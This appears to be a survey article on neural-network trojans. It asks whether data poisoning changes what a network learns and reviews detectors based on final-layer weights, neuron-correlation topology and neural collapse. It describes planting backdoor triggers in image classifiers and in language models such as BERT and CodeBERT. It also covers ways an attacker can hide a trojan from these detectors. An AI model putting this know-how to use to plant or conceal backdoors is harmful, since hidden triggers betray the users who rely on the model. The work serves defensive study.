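# How inserting a trojan changes what a neural network learns

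## What a trojan is, and what it would mean for one to change inductive bias

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. The behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network works normally, so its users have no obvious reason to suspect anything. Much of the research on trojans concerns how to find one in a trained network. A more basic question is whether planting a trojan changes how the network generalises from its training data, or whether the network learns what it would have learned anyway, plus one more easy rule.

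A network can be trained to sort images of handwritten digits into ten classes. Training on many labelled images sets its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. To insert a trojan, an attacker copies some images of the digit 9, adds a small white mark to the upper left corner of each copy, labels the copies 0 and mixes them into the training set. After training, the network classifies ordinary 9s correctly but classifies marked 9s as 0. The digit 0 is the target class, the output that the trojan forces. A clean model, meaning a network of the same kind that hasn't been tampered with, classifies both as 9.

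*Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this example and writes a triggered image as x̃ = (1 − m)x + mδ, where x is the original image, m is a mask that gives the trigger's position and δ is the trigger's content. If f is the clean model and f̃ the trojaned one, the attacker wants f̃(x̃) to be the target class and f̃(x) to equal f(x) on every image without the trigger. The second requirement defeats ordinary testing, because an owner normally checks a network on images held back from training, and none of those has a white mark in the corner.

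Researchers describe an attack with a few standard quantities. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network produces the output the attacker chose. The poison fraction is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label.

### BadNets

Zheng and colleagues credit *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first trojan attack on deep networks. In the outsourced training it considers, a user sends a network's design to a contractor, gets back weights, and accepts them if accuracy on held-back images is high enough. Gu and colleagues played the contractor. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their untampered network reached 99.5% accuracy. They then tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, using a single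 bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. Error on triggered images, counted against the attacker's labels, was at most 0.09%, so the attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. A poison fraction of 10% was enough for the attack to work. Larger fractions made the trojan more reliable but somewhat reduced clean accuracy.

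The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs. When the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, the network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the untampered network. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

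However, the averages hide a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, in all three networks trained to misread stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs (the other two used stickers of a bomb and a flower). The drop was 12 points in the network trained with the bomb sticker. The dataset was small and there was one network per sticker, so chance may account for part of this. Still, a network with a trojan can pass a test of average accuracy and differ from a clean model in ways that a closer look at ordinary inputs would reveal.

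Gu and colleagues explained their idea by describing a clean network, a second network beside it that only detects the trigger, and a final layer that overrides the clean answer when the detector fires. A trojan built this way would leave the original network unchanged. But the attacker cannot change the architecture the user specified, so the detector has to share layers and weights with the normal task. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to be used only for the trigger. In a traffic-sign network they found no such filters, but they did find groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present. Both findings resemble a separate detector, but they come from looking at filters and average activity, which reveal little about whether the rest of the network is what clean training would have produced.

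### Inductive bias and simplicity bias

A training set never determines what a network should do on every possible input. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that any number of classifiers fit the same data perfectly but behave differently on other inputs. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it arrive at one of these classifiers rather than another.

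*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was at the top left or bottom right, so a rule based on either shape or location would fit them perfectly. People use shape, but the network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects to new places. Nothing in the pictures favoured location over shape, so the preference came from the learner. A convolutional network would have learned differently, because it applies the same small filters at every position in the image and so cannot use location at all. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the term restriction bias for such a limit on which classifiers are available, and preference bias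 for a tendency to favour some of the available ones.

The preference that matters most for trojans is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to pick up simple predictive features first. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews several studies in which networks learned simple functions before complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong this tendency can be, using datasets in which simple and complex features both predicted the label. They ranked features by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. In one dataset, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros paired with cars and ones with trucks. Either half was nearly enough to predict the label, and a standard network reached 95.4%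 accuracy from the vehicles alone. When both halves were available, four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. Shuffling the vehicles among the images made essentially no difference to the outputs, while shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. In a separate synthetic dataset, small networks relied on the simple feature even though it predicted the label only 95% of the time and the complex features always did.

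Shah and colleagues mention backdoor attacks as one way attackers exploit this weakness. A trigger made of a few fixed pixels in a fixed place is about as simple as a visual feature can be. In their images, however, the two features always agreed, so a network could ignore one of them without doing worse in training. In a poisoned training set, most images have no trigger, and on the few that do, the trigger contradicts the digit. The network therefore cannot ignore the digits the way Shah's networks ignored the vehicles. It has to learn both features, and to classify by the trigger when one is present.

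Simplicity bias is also not a fully settled concept. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that there is no general, rigorous definition of a "feature", which is why demonstrations tend to use partly artificial data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) traces the bias to architecture, particularly neurons' activation functions, and says that gradient descent (the usual step-by-step method of adjusting weights) reinforces it. The paper adds that the bias remains hard to measure in large models.

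The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model learning as a search for the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. With few examples L(p) dominates and a cheap shortcut wins. With many examples a more complex rule can pay for itself through better predictions. In their experiments on coloured digits, networks moved from one feature to another along the path that this formula predicts. By the same accounting a trigger ought to be attractive at a low poison fraction, because "this mark means 0" takes few bits to describe and removes a large penalty on every poisoned image. That is an extrapolation from their model, which they did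 not test on trojans.

### Two ways to measure a change

Strictly speaking, inductive bias belongs to a learner, not to the trained network it produces. The learner consists of an architecture, a way of setting the initial weights and an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts them). Sterkenburg and colleagues make this distinction explicit by writing the classifier as A(S), the output of a learning algorithm A given a training sample S. An attacker who adds images to the training set changes S but not A, so in this strict sense a trojan does not change inductive bias.

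Whether a trojan changes inductive bias depends on how the term is defined, and researchers define it differently. Geirhos and colleagues include the training data in inductive bias, along with architecture, loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and optimisation. Under that definition, poisoning the data changes the bias by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate. Inserting a trojan can also involve changing the optimiser's settings. In some of their digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the number of images per training step before training would converge. The learner therefore changed in these cases, and a comparison with a clean model would mix the effect of the trojan with the effect of the new settings.

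Two questions about the trained network can replace the literal one, and experiments can answer both.

One is how the network behaves on inputs that its training data did not settle, such as the star in a moon's usual place. For a digit classifier, candidates include a badly smudged numeral, a letter of the alphabet, or a 9 with the white mark in the wrong corner. The ordinary triggered 9 does not qualify, because the attacker's labels settled it, and a network that calls it 0 has learned what it was shown. A changed inductive bias in this sense means that trojaned and clean networks behave differently on unsettled inputs. Two clean networks with different random initial weights also disagree on some of these inputs, so a difference counts as an effect of the trojan only if it is larger than the usual difference between clean networks.

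The other question is what the network learns when training continues from its weights. The strict sense of inductive bias applies again here, because the old weights are the initial weights of a new learner. If the learner arrives at a different rule from trojaned weights than it would from clean weights, given the same new data, then the trojan has changed its inductive bias.

Gu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this. They took a trojaned network for American signs, kept its convolutional layers fixed and retrained the remaining layers on Swedish signs without any triggers. On clean Swedish signs, the retrained network scored 74.9%, against 72.7% for a network that started from untampered weights. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2%. The neurons that had responded to the trigger still did so. This shows that part of a trojan can survive retraining,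 as expected when the layers that contain it stay fixed. It does not show that the trojan changed how the network learned the Swedish signs.

How much a trojan could alter what comes next depends on how training works inside the network. In the lazy regime the weights w move so little from their initial values w₀ that the network stays close to a linear approximation,

h(w₀) + Dh(w₀)(w − w₀),

where h(w) is the network with weights w and Dh(w₀) describes how its output responds to small changes in them. The internal features stay nearly fixed, and training mainly adjusts how much each one contributes. In the feature-learning regime the features themselves adapt to the data. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) illustrates the contrast with a small two-layer network. From modest initial weights, training recovers the features that generated the data. From large initial weights,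 it fits the same data about equally well while the weights barely move, and it does not recover those features. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) adds that lazy training follows from particular choices in setting up a network and that even infinitely wide networks can escape it, sometimes with better results.

A lazy network can learn a trojan's trigger only by reweighting features its initial weights already supplied, and any further training starts from almost the same features as before. In the feature-learning regime, poisoned images can reshape features that clean images also use, so a lasting change in how the network learns is much more plausible.

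### What a defender can look for

In practice, a defender rarely has the poisoned training set. In the case Zheng and colleagues consider realistic, the defender has a trained model and a handful of clean images but doesn't know the trigger. The defender must then either search for the trigger or find some other difference between the suspect network and a clean one.

Searching for the trigger is called trigger inversion. The defender starts with clean images and looks for a small pattern that pushes the network towards a particular class when added to them. There are usually too many possible patterns to try them all. A computer could try every black-and-white patch of three by three pixels on a 28-by-28 digit image, because there are only 512 patterns and 676 positions. With 256 shades of grey, however, the number of patterns rises to about 5 × 10²¹, and the trigger may not be a square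 patch. Detectors therefore use gradient descent to improve a guess step by step, with no guarantee of finding the real trigger.

Trigger inversion can also produce false positives by finding natural trojans, which are patterns that work like triggers in a model nobody tampered with. Simplicity bias makes such patterns more likely. Shah and colleagues computed a single small change that altered an ordinary network's predictions on many of their digit-and-vehicle images, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digit half, where it touched only a few pixels. The network relied on one simple feature, so a small alteration to that feature was enough to change its predictions.

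The other route is to look for a signature, a difference between trojaned and clean models that can be measured without knowing the trigger. Weight analysis looks for one in the model's parameters, without running the model. Other methods run the model. Zheng and colleagues, for example, feed it clean images and record which neurons become active together. Researchers often report a detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

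If a trojan changes a network's inductive bias, meaning how it generalizes beyond its training data, a defender can find evidence of the trojan by testing inputs unrelated to the trigger. If the trojan only adds a narrow rule, those tests won't reveal it, though the rule must still be stored somewhere in the weights and might be detectable there.

Researchers hold three views on how a trojan affects a network. The first is that learning a trojan alters the network so widely that a defender can detect the change without knowing the trigger. The second is that the network learns the trigger like any other easy feature, often early in training, and otherwise learns what it would have learned from clean data. The third is that an attacker with enough control over training can plant a trojan so that no feasible test will distinguish the network from a clean one.

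## The view that a trojan leaves a mark on the whole network

Between 2020 and 2024, several groups working on trojan detection argued that learning a trojan always changes a network in ways a defender can measure, even without knowing anything about the trigger. They began with a general argument about optimisation and then proposed examining the last layer of weights, the correlations between neurons, and the geometry that networks settle into late in training.

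### The extra-constraint argument

Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020) made an early version of this argument in *Cassandra*. They treat the requirement to send triggered images to the attacker's class as an additional constraint on the optimisation, which they argue has two effects. The network's decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where its answer switches from one class to another, have to move to accommodate the triggered images. The network also has to become more responsive to small local patterns, because the trigger is one. They also hypothesise that fooling a trojaned network should take smaller changes to an image than fooling a clean one.

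In this argument, A is the set of all weight settings that fit the clean images, and B is the set of those that also fit the poisoned images. B is a subset of A, but clean training does not favor B, because nothing in the clean data would lead a network to classify a marked 9 as a 0. A trojaned network and a clean one therefore compute different functions.

This is hard to dispute, but it guarantees a difference only on triggered images, which the defender doesn't have. The separate trigger detector imagined in *BadNets* would satisfy the extra constraint without changing anything else. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that training within a fixed architecture doesn't produce such a separate detector. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and support it with a trojan detector. For each network, they computed small changes that make it misclassify most images, then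 trained a second network to recognise trojans from those changes. It classified 92.0% of networks correctly in a collection of 1,000 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned. The trojaned and clean networks in that collection therefore did differ, but the detector's accuracy cannot show that the boundaries moved for the reason given. The claim about local patterns also doesn't cover every trigger, because a trigger can be a colour filter over the whole image.

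### The weights of the target class

A year later Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, turned the general argument into a prediction about one layer. The last layer of a classifier receives a list of features z, which the earlier layers have computed from the image, and gives class i the score Wᵢ · z. Here Wᵢ is the row of weights that belongs to class i. Training repeatedly updates each row by

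Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η (y − ŷ)ᵢ z,

averaged over training images. The step size is η, y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, and ŷ contains the probabilities that the network currently gives to the classes. The term (y − ŷ)ᵢ is positive only when the image has label i. Over the course of training, then, row i accumulates positive multiples of the features of its own class and negative multiples of the features of every other class.

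Poisoned images disturb this pattern. A 9 with a small white mark still looks mostly like a 9, so its features are z + Δ, where z is the features of the plain 9 and Δ is what the mark adds. But its label is the target class t, so training on it adds 9-like features to row t. If the attacker poisons images from every class, row t accumulates positive multiples of features from all of them, and no other row does. In most image networks z comes out of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the features are never negative. Fields and colleagues therefore expect the average weight in row t to be higher than in the other rows. They also argue, more intuitively, that the trigger has to outweigh the high score the network gives to 9 before the network will classify a 9 as a 0. This is easier if row 0 already responds to the features of every digit.

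To find such a row they use Dixon's Q test, an old statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample. They average the weights in each row, sort the averages and compute

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

A value near 1 means that one row's average is far above the rest. The cut-off depends on the number of classes. With eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence, and the class whose row has the largest average is the suspected target.

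The following invented numbers illustrate the test. They are average row weights, in thousandths, for two digit classifiers that differ only in the row for 0.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned network, target 0 | 31 | −7 | −3 | −10 | −1 | −12 | −5 | −8 | −9 | −6 |
| Clean network | 1 | −7 | −3 | −10 | −1 | −12 | −5 | −8 | −9 | −6 |

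In the trojaned network the largest average is 31, the second largest is −1 and the smallest is −12, so Q = 32/43, or about 0.74. In the clean network the largest is 1, and Q = 2/13, or about 0.15. The cut-off for ten classes is somewhat lower than for eight, so the test would flag the trojaned network and identify class 0 as the trojan's target. It would pass the clean network, even though row 0 also has the largest average in that network.

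Fields and colleagues evaluated the test on more than 700 networks, covering five datasets and six types of trigger. Most of these networks (174 trojaned and 502 clean) came from TrojAI, a public benchmark with many architectures and poison fractions from 2% to 50%. For the trojaned networks whose triggers were small coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of trojaned networks and falsely flagged 3.8% of clean ones. The other trojaned networks had Instagram filters as triggers, which alter the whole image. For these, the paper's text reports 2% missed at a false-alarm rate of 9%, but its table reports 16.3% missed at the same rate. The figure in the text is probably a mistake, because in the table even a threshold loose enough to flag 44.6% of clean networks still missed 4.7% of trojaned ones. The headline claim of 98% detection with under 4% false alarms matches only the polygon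 results. Fields and colleagues also chose these thresholds using the same networks they were scoring, which tends to overstate a detector's accuracy.

On German traffic signs, the test ranked all 40 trojaned networks above all 20 clean ones, with triggers from 2 × 2 to 12 × 12 pixels and poison fractions from 10% to 50%. Poisoning usually adds images to the target class, and a bigger class might raise its own row even without a trojan. To check this, Fields and colleagues compared a target class with 210 training images to one with 2,250, and the target row stood out in both cases. Across the TrojAI networks, Q rose with the poison fraction (correlations of 0.27 for polygon triggers and 0.51 for filter triggers), so an attacker who poisons more data to make the trojan reliable also tends to make it easier to detect.

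They also examined networks from TrojanNN, an attack that starts from a trained clean network, picks out influential neurons, designs a trigger to excite them and retrains only part of the network. The target row was a clear outlier in two face-recognition networks and two speech networks, even though one would expect this attack to leave a smaller trace. The test failed on an age classifier. The target row's average rose and the others fell, as predicted, but the target row had started unusually low and did not rise enough to pass them. A defender could have seen the change only by comparing the trojaned network with the original clean one.

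An attacker who knows about the test can try to defeat it. Fields and colleagues tried this themselves by adding a training penalty on the gap between the target row's average and the overall average. The penalty brought the target row into line with the others. It also reduced clean accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8% and attack success from 99.1% to 98.3%, and it created a new anomaly, a large group of weights in the target row with nearly the same small negative value. This is encouraging for supporters of the view, since hiding one mark created another. But accuracy and attack success fell only slightly, and Fields and colleagues tried only one way of hiding the mark.

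The derivation assumes one target class and a trigger that works on every class, so the signature should be weak or absent when either assumption fails. If the trigger instead turns each digit into the next one, with 9 becoming 0, every row gains the features of exactly one other class and none stands out. With two target classes, both rows can rise without either being an outlier. If row 4 in the example above had an average of 30, Q would fall to 1/43, or about 0.02. If the attacker poisons only 9s, as in the earlier digit example, the target row gains features from just one extra class, so the effect should be much weaker.

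Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the signature outside image networks. They studied language models trained on program code, such as CodeBERT and CodeT5, after fine-tuning them to classify either whether a piece of code is vulnerable or whether two pieces do the same thing. The trigger was a renamed variable or a line of code with no effect, and the poison fraction was 2–5%. They plotted the final-layer weights of both classes and found no shift in the target class. They then froze all the pretrained weights and trained only the classifier layer, which should have confined the trojan to the layer they were inspecting. They still saw no visible shift, even in models where the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time.

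Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the trojan over more weights and that subtle code triggers require only small changes. The number of classes also matters, because with two classes the second-largest average is also the smallest, so Q equals 1 for every network, trojaned or clean. Comparing plots by eye is a weaker test than the one used on images. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, describes a similar negative result from another study led by Hussain, which compared clean and poisoned CodeBERT layer by layer and found no significant difference in attention weights and biases.

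The original finding spread to the literature on language models anyway. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) lists it as an example of weight analysis without mentioning that the evidence came from image and speech networks. The paper also describes detectors that train a classifier on final-layer weights instead of testing for one predicted outlier.

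### Loops and short cuts between neurons

Zheng and colleagues looked for the mark in how neurons behave together. They started from the neuroscience maxim that neurons that fire together wire together, and treated two neurons as connected if their activations rise and fall together, even if the architecture doesn't link them directly.

The method feeds images through the network and records every neuron's activation on each image. For each pair of neurons i and j, it computes the correlation ρᵢⱼ and defines their distance as 1 − ρᵢⱼ, so perfectly correlated neurons are at distance 0 and uncorrelated ones at distance 1. It then raises a threshold t from zero. When t reaches the distance between two neurons, the method joins them with an edge, and when three neurons are all joined to each other, it fills in the triangle between them. Each neuron starts as a separate piece. As t grows, pieces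 merge, loops of edges appear, and filled triangles eventually close the loops. The method records the threshold at which each piece merges into another and the thresholds at which each loop appears and closes. The difference between a loop's two thresholds is its persistence. Loops with high persistence are large-scale features of the network's activity, while short-lived loops are mostly noise.

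Zheng and colleagues trained 70 clean and 70 trojaned networks on handwritten digits and fed all 140 the same mixture of clean and triggered images. Two measurements differed between the groups at the 99% significance level. In trojaned networks, the pieces merged earlier, because neurons were more strongly correlated on average, and the most persistent loop lasted longer. That loop often contained an edge between a layer near the input and a layer near the output. They interpret this edge as a shortcut. Early layers can recognise a small mark, and the final answer depends heavily on whether the mark is there, so some late neurons become strongly correlated with some early ones.

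This result is less surprising because the triggered images set off the trojan, and the comparison records the effect. A defender can't feed in triggered images, so Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a few clean images, altering one pixel or small patch at a time. The two groups still differed. This second result is the one that supports the view, because it suggests that the trojan affects the network's activity even when the trigger is absent.

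The evidence for the short cuts themselves is weaker. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues measure how many layers the relevant edges cross. The average is higher for trojaned networks, but only about 10 of the 70 had distinctly long short cuts among their most persistent loops. They say further study is needed to explain why these ten differ from the rest. Later accounts omit this qualification. For instance, a 2024 paper on neural collapse summarises the work as finding that triggers introduce an unusual number of connections between early and late layers.

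Zheng and colleagues also analyze a simple case in which four clusters of points sit at the corners of a square. The lower two are ordinary data, classified by whether they are on the left or the right. The upper two are the same data with the trigger added and the classes swapped by the attacker. A clean classifier only needs to tell left from right, while a trojaned one must also tell up from down and combine the two answers. They write out the weights of one clean and one trojaned network, each with two hidden layers of four neurons. In Theorem 1, they prove that both networks have an error as small as one likes if the clusters are far enough apart, and that the networks' records of loops differ by at least 0.9 in bottleneck distance, a standard way to compare such records.

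Working through the correlations shows where the gap comes from. The trojaned network has one loop, which appears at a threshold of about 0.42 and closes at about 1.33, and the clean network has none. The loop's persistence is therefore 0.91. (Under the paper's own definition of bottleneck distance, a loop with no counterpart counts for only half its persistence, which would make the distance about 0.46. The difference between the networks is real either way.)

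The theorem proves that a trojaned network and a clean network with different topology exist. It doesn't show that training would produce those two networks, since Zheng and colleagues set the weights by hand, and it doesn't rule out other networks that do the same tasks without such a loop. The calculation also uses all four clusters, half of which carry the trigger, so the result doesn't apply to clean inputs alone. A second theorem shows that with enough images the measured topology is close to the true one. A gap between two particular networks is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling error, but the theorem doesn't explain what causes it.

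The method detected trojaned networks well among those Zheng and colleagues trained themselves, with AUCs between 0.89 and 0.97. On TrojAI networks from a public competition, the AUC was 0.87 for the ResNet architecture and 0.69 for DenseNet. The detector is a classifier trained on twelve topological measurements from networks already known to be clean or trojaned, so it may pick up differences that have little to do with short cuts.

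This signature should survive some attacks that would defeat the final-layer test, because it doesn't depend on a target class, and the home-made networks had a trigger that worked on only one source class. The signature should be weaker where early layers can't recognise the trigger. If the trigger is a kind of object or a style of picture, the network must process most of the image before it can respond, so there is no reason for early and late neurons to change together.

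### Neural collapse

The most recent of these proposals, *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024), concerns neural collapse, a regularity in how clean networks finish training. The paper comes partly from the group that found the final-layer signature. (Its first author is Xihe Gu, not the Tianyu Gu of *BadNets*.) Neural collapse is the tendency of large classifiers to settle into a very symmetric arrangement when training continues after they already fit every training image. The features of all images in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equal in length and spread as far apart in angle as possible. The rows of the final weight matrix line up with these means, and the network comes to assign each image to the class whose mean is nearest.

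The angle follows from a short calculation. If K vectors of length 1 have the same cosine c between every pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. A squared length cannot be negative, so c cannot be lower than −1/(K − 1), and the vectors reach this limit when they sum to zero. At this limit, the vectors for two classes point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, and those for three classes are 120 degrees apart. With ten classes the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees, and with a hundred the angle is only slightly more than 90 degrees. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

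A trojan treats one class differently from the others, because the trigger has to make the network assign any image to the target class. Gu and colleagues predict that this asymmetry conflicts with the symmetry of neural collapse. They measured each part of the collapse, with zero meaning perfect collapse, in networks trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and on the German traffic signs.

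| Departure from perfect collapse | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 5% poison | Traffic signs, clean | Traffic signs, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features within a class | 0.8917 | 0.8830 | 0.1567 | 5.0615 |
| Unequal lengths of weight rows | 0.0089 | 0.0527 | 0.1796 | 0.2798 |
| Unequal angles between weight rows | 0.0518 | 0.0520 | 0.0625 | 0.0988 |
| Mismatch between weights and class means | 0.0174 | 0.0254 | 0.1419 | 0.2376 |
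| Disagreement with the nearest class mean | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.1680 |

On CIFAR-100, the trojan broke the symmetry of equal length. The row lengths became about six times as uneven at a poison fraction of 5% and nearly twice as uneven at 1%, while the angles hardly changed. On the traffic signs, almost every measure got worse, most of all the spread within classes. By a few measures, such as the spread within classes on CIFAR-100, the trojaned networks collapsed slightly more fully than the clean ones, although Gu and colleagues write that clean networks always collapse at least as fully. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, they saw no significant difference in the spread or in the nearest-mean rule.

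The uneven lengths come from the target class, whose row was consistently shorter than the others in their CIFAR-10 networks. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the target row has a higher average weight, because a row can have a higher average and still be shorter if its weights are small and mostly positive. For example, the row (1, 1) has an average of 1 and a length of about 1.4, while the row (3, −3) has an average of 0 and a length of about 4.2.

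It isn't clear how much of the disruption comes from the trigger. Gu and colleagues poison an image by removing it from its own class and adding it to the target class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so at a poison fraction of 5% the target class grows to roughly 3,000 images while the others shrink to about 475. Their clean networks learned from equal classes, so the comparison mixes the effect of the trigger with the effect of unequal class sizes. The traffic-sign results show that class sizes could matter, because those classes are unequal from the start and the clean network's row lengths were already about 20 times as uneven as those of the clean CIFAR-100 network. A defender who found uneven rows in a single suspect network could not tell whether the trigger or the class sizes caused them. The measures that involve features are even less useful to a defender, because by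 definition they average over the training images, including the poisoned ones.

Gu and colleagues used the idea to remove trojans rather than detect them. They replaced the final layer with a randomly oriented but perfectly symmetric one, froze it, and retrained the other layers on a small set of clean images. On CIFAR-10, with clean images amounting to 5% of the training set, this reduced the success rate of a *BadNets* attack from 95% to about 3%. Ordinary retraining on the same images reduced it to 10% on average, so most of the reduction came from retraining, and the symmetric layer added a smaller improvement.

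Like the final-layer test, this signature depends on the trojan having a single target class. If the trigger moves every class to the next one, each class loases and gains the same number of images, so there is no obvious reason for the symmetry to break. The signature should also be fainter in networks whose training stopped early, since collapse is strongest long after a network fits its training data. Gu and colleagues trained their networks for 350 passes through the data, although about 120 were enough to fit it.

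An experiment that Gu and colleagues ran to test their removal method raises a more serious difficulty. They let the attacker fix the final layer as a perfectly symmetric frame before training, then poisoned the data as usual. The attack still succeeded 90.65% of the time, compared with 95.06% for the ordinary version, and clean accuracy was 87.68%, compared with 88.95%. This shows that a trojan can work without an asymmetric final layer, although poisoning usually produces one. Gu and colleagues instead take the lower success rate as support for their claim that trojans are incompatible with neural collapse. Fixing the final layer should also defeat the test of Fields and colleagues, because it sets the average of every row before the network sees a poisoned image. Any mark in such a network would have to be in the earlier layers.

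## The view that a trojan is ordinary learning of an easy feature

Gradient descent handles poisoned and clean images in the same way, computing each change to the weights from an image, its label and the current weights. If a white mark in the corner always comes with the label 0, the network learns to use the mark for the same reason that it learns to use the loop of a 9. According to this view, a trojan exploits a network's bias towards simple, predictive features without changing it.

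If this view is right, networks should learn triggers early in training, because they learn simple features first. Anything that makes ordinary features easier to learn, such as more examples, should also make triggers easier to learn. Some patterns should also work like triggers in networks that nobody has tampered with, because ordinary data also contain simple features that predict a class.

### How quickly networks learn a trigger

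Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, split the training loss into a part for clean examples and a part for poisoned ones:

L = E_clean[ℓ(f(x), y)] + E_poisoned[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where ℓ is the loss on one example and E is an average. They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with a poison fraction of 10% and tracked both averages. They did this for nine attacks, with triggers ranging from small patches of pixels to changes that target the network's internal features. In all nine cases, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). In six cases it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss also fell faster for attacks with higher success rates, and faster still when the poison fraction was larger.

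Li and colleagues argue that a network learns poisoned images faster than clean ones because the poisoned task is simpler. Some clean images are hard to classify, so the average loss on clean images takes many epochs to fall. The poisoned images share a trigger and a label, so one rule covers them all. Li and colleagues also argue that an attack needs this speed to work, because an attacker who can poison only a few images must use a trigger that the network can learn from few examples. Of the six attacks they tested at lower poison fractions, four succeeded almost every time when 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (0.5%) were poisoned.

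Networks may not always learn poisoned examples before clean ones. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on clean examples early in training, and note that it covered only simple *BadNets* attacks. But *BadNets* was also one of the nine attacks they tested themselves, and their network learned its poisoned examples faster, so the order may depend on details of the training. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) examine rapid learning, among other phenomena, in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences.

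Li and colleagues found that a defender who controls training can't stop a trojan just by throwing out the images that the network learns first. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images to succeed, and after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too. Their own method widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images. Early in training, whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, the method reverses the update to push the loss back up, but poisoned examples tend to fall well below the threshold anyway. The method then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the network to get them wrong. According to Li and colleagues, the resulting networks are almost as accurate on clean images as networks trained on clean data, and the attacks succeed about as often as random guessing would.

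That result fits the idea that a trojan is an easy rule that training can remove without much damage to the rest of what the network has learned. However, two networks with similar accuracy can differ on inputs for which the training data does not determine the output. The comparison of learning speeds also uses the average clean example, and it would be fairer to compare triggers with natural features that are just as simple. Researchers who think a trojan changes the whole network can accept that triggers are easy to learn.

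### Low and high frequencies

One explanation for the speed comes from Fourier analysis, which splits a function into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. Frequency here describes the mapping from inputs to outputs, not the input itself. A low-frequency mapping changes gradually as its input changes, while a high-frequency one can give very different outputs for similar inputs. Neural networks tend to fit the low-frequency part first, which is known as the frequency principle.

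Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, applied this idea to BERT, a language model, while training it to judge whether film reviews were positive. They used two kinds of trigger, rare strings of letters such as "cf" and "mn", and the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". They measured the mapping from clean reviews to their labels separately from the mapping from triggered reviews to the attacker's label. For each, they filtered the model's outputs y into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part and computed

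low-frequency ratio = ‖y_low‖ / ‖y‖ and high-frequency ratio = ‖y_high‖ / ‖y‖,

where ‖y‖ is the overall size of the outputs. A filter of this kind smooths the outputs across similar inputs. If four similar reviews have outputs of 1, −1, 1 and −1, smoothing brings them all close to 0, so nearly everything is high-frequency. If the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 1, smoothing changes nothing and everything is low-frequency.

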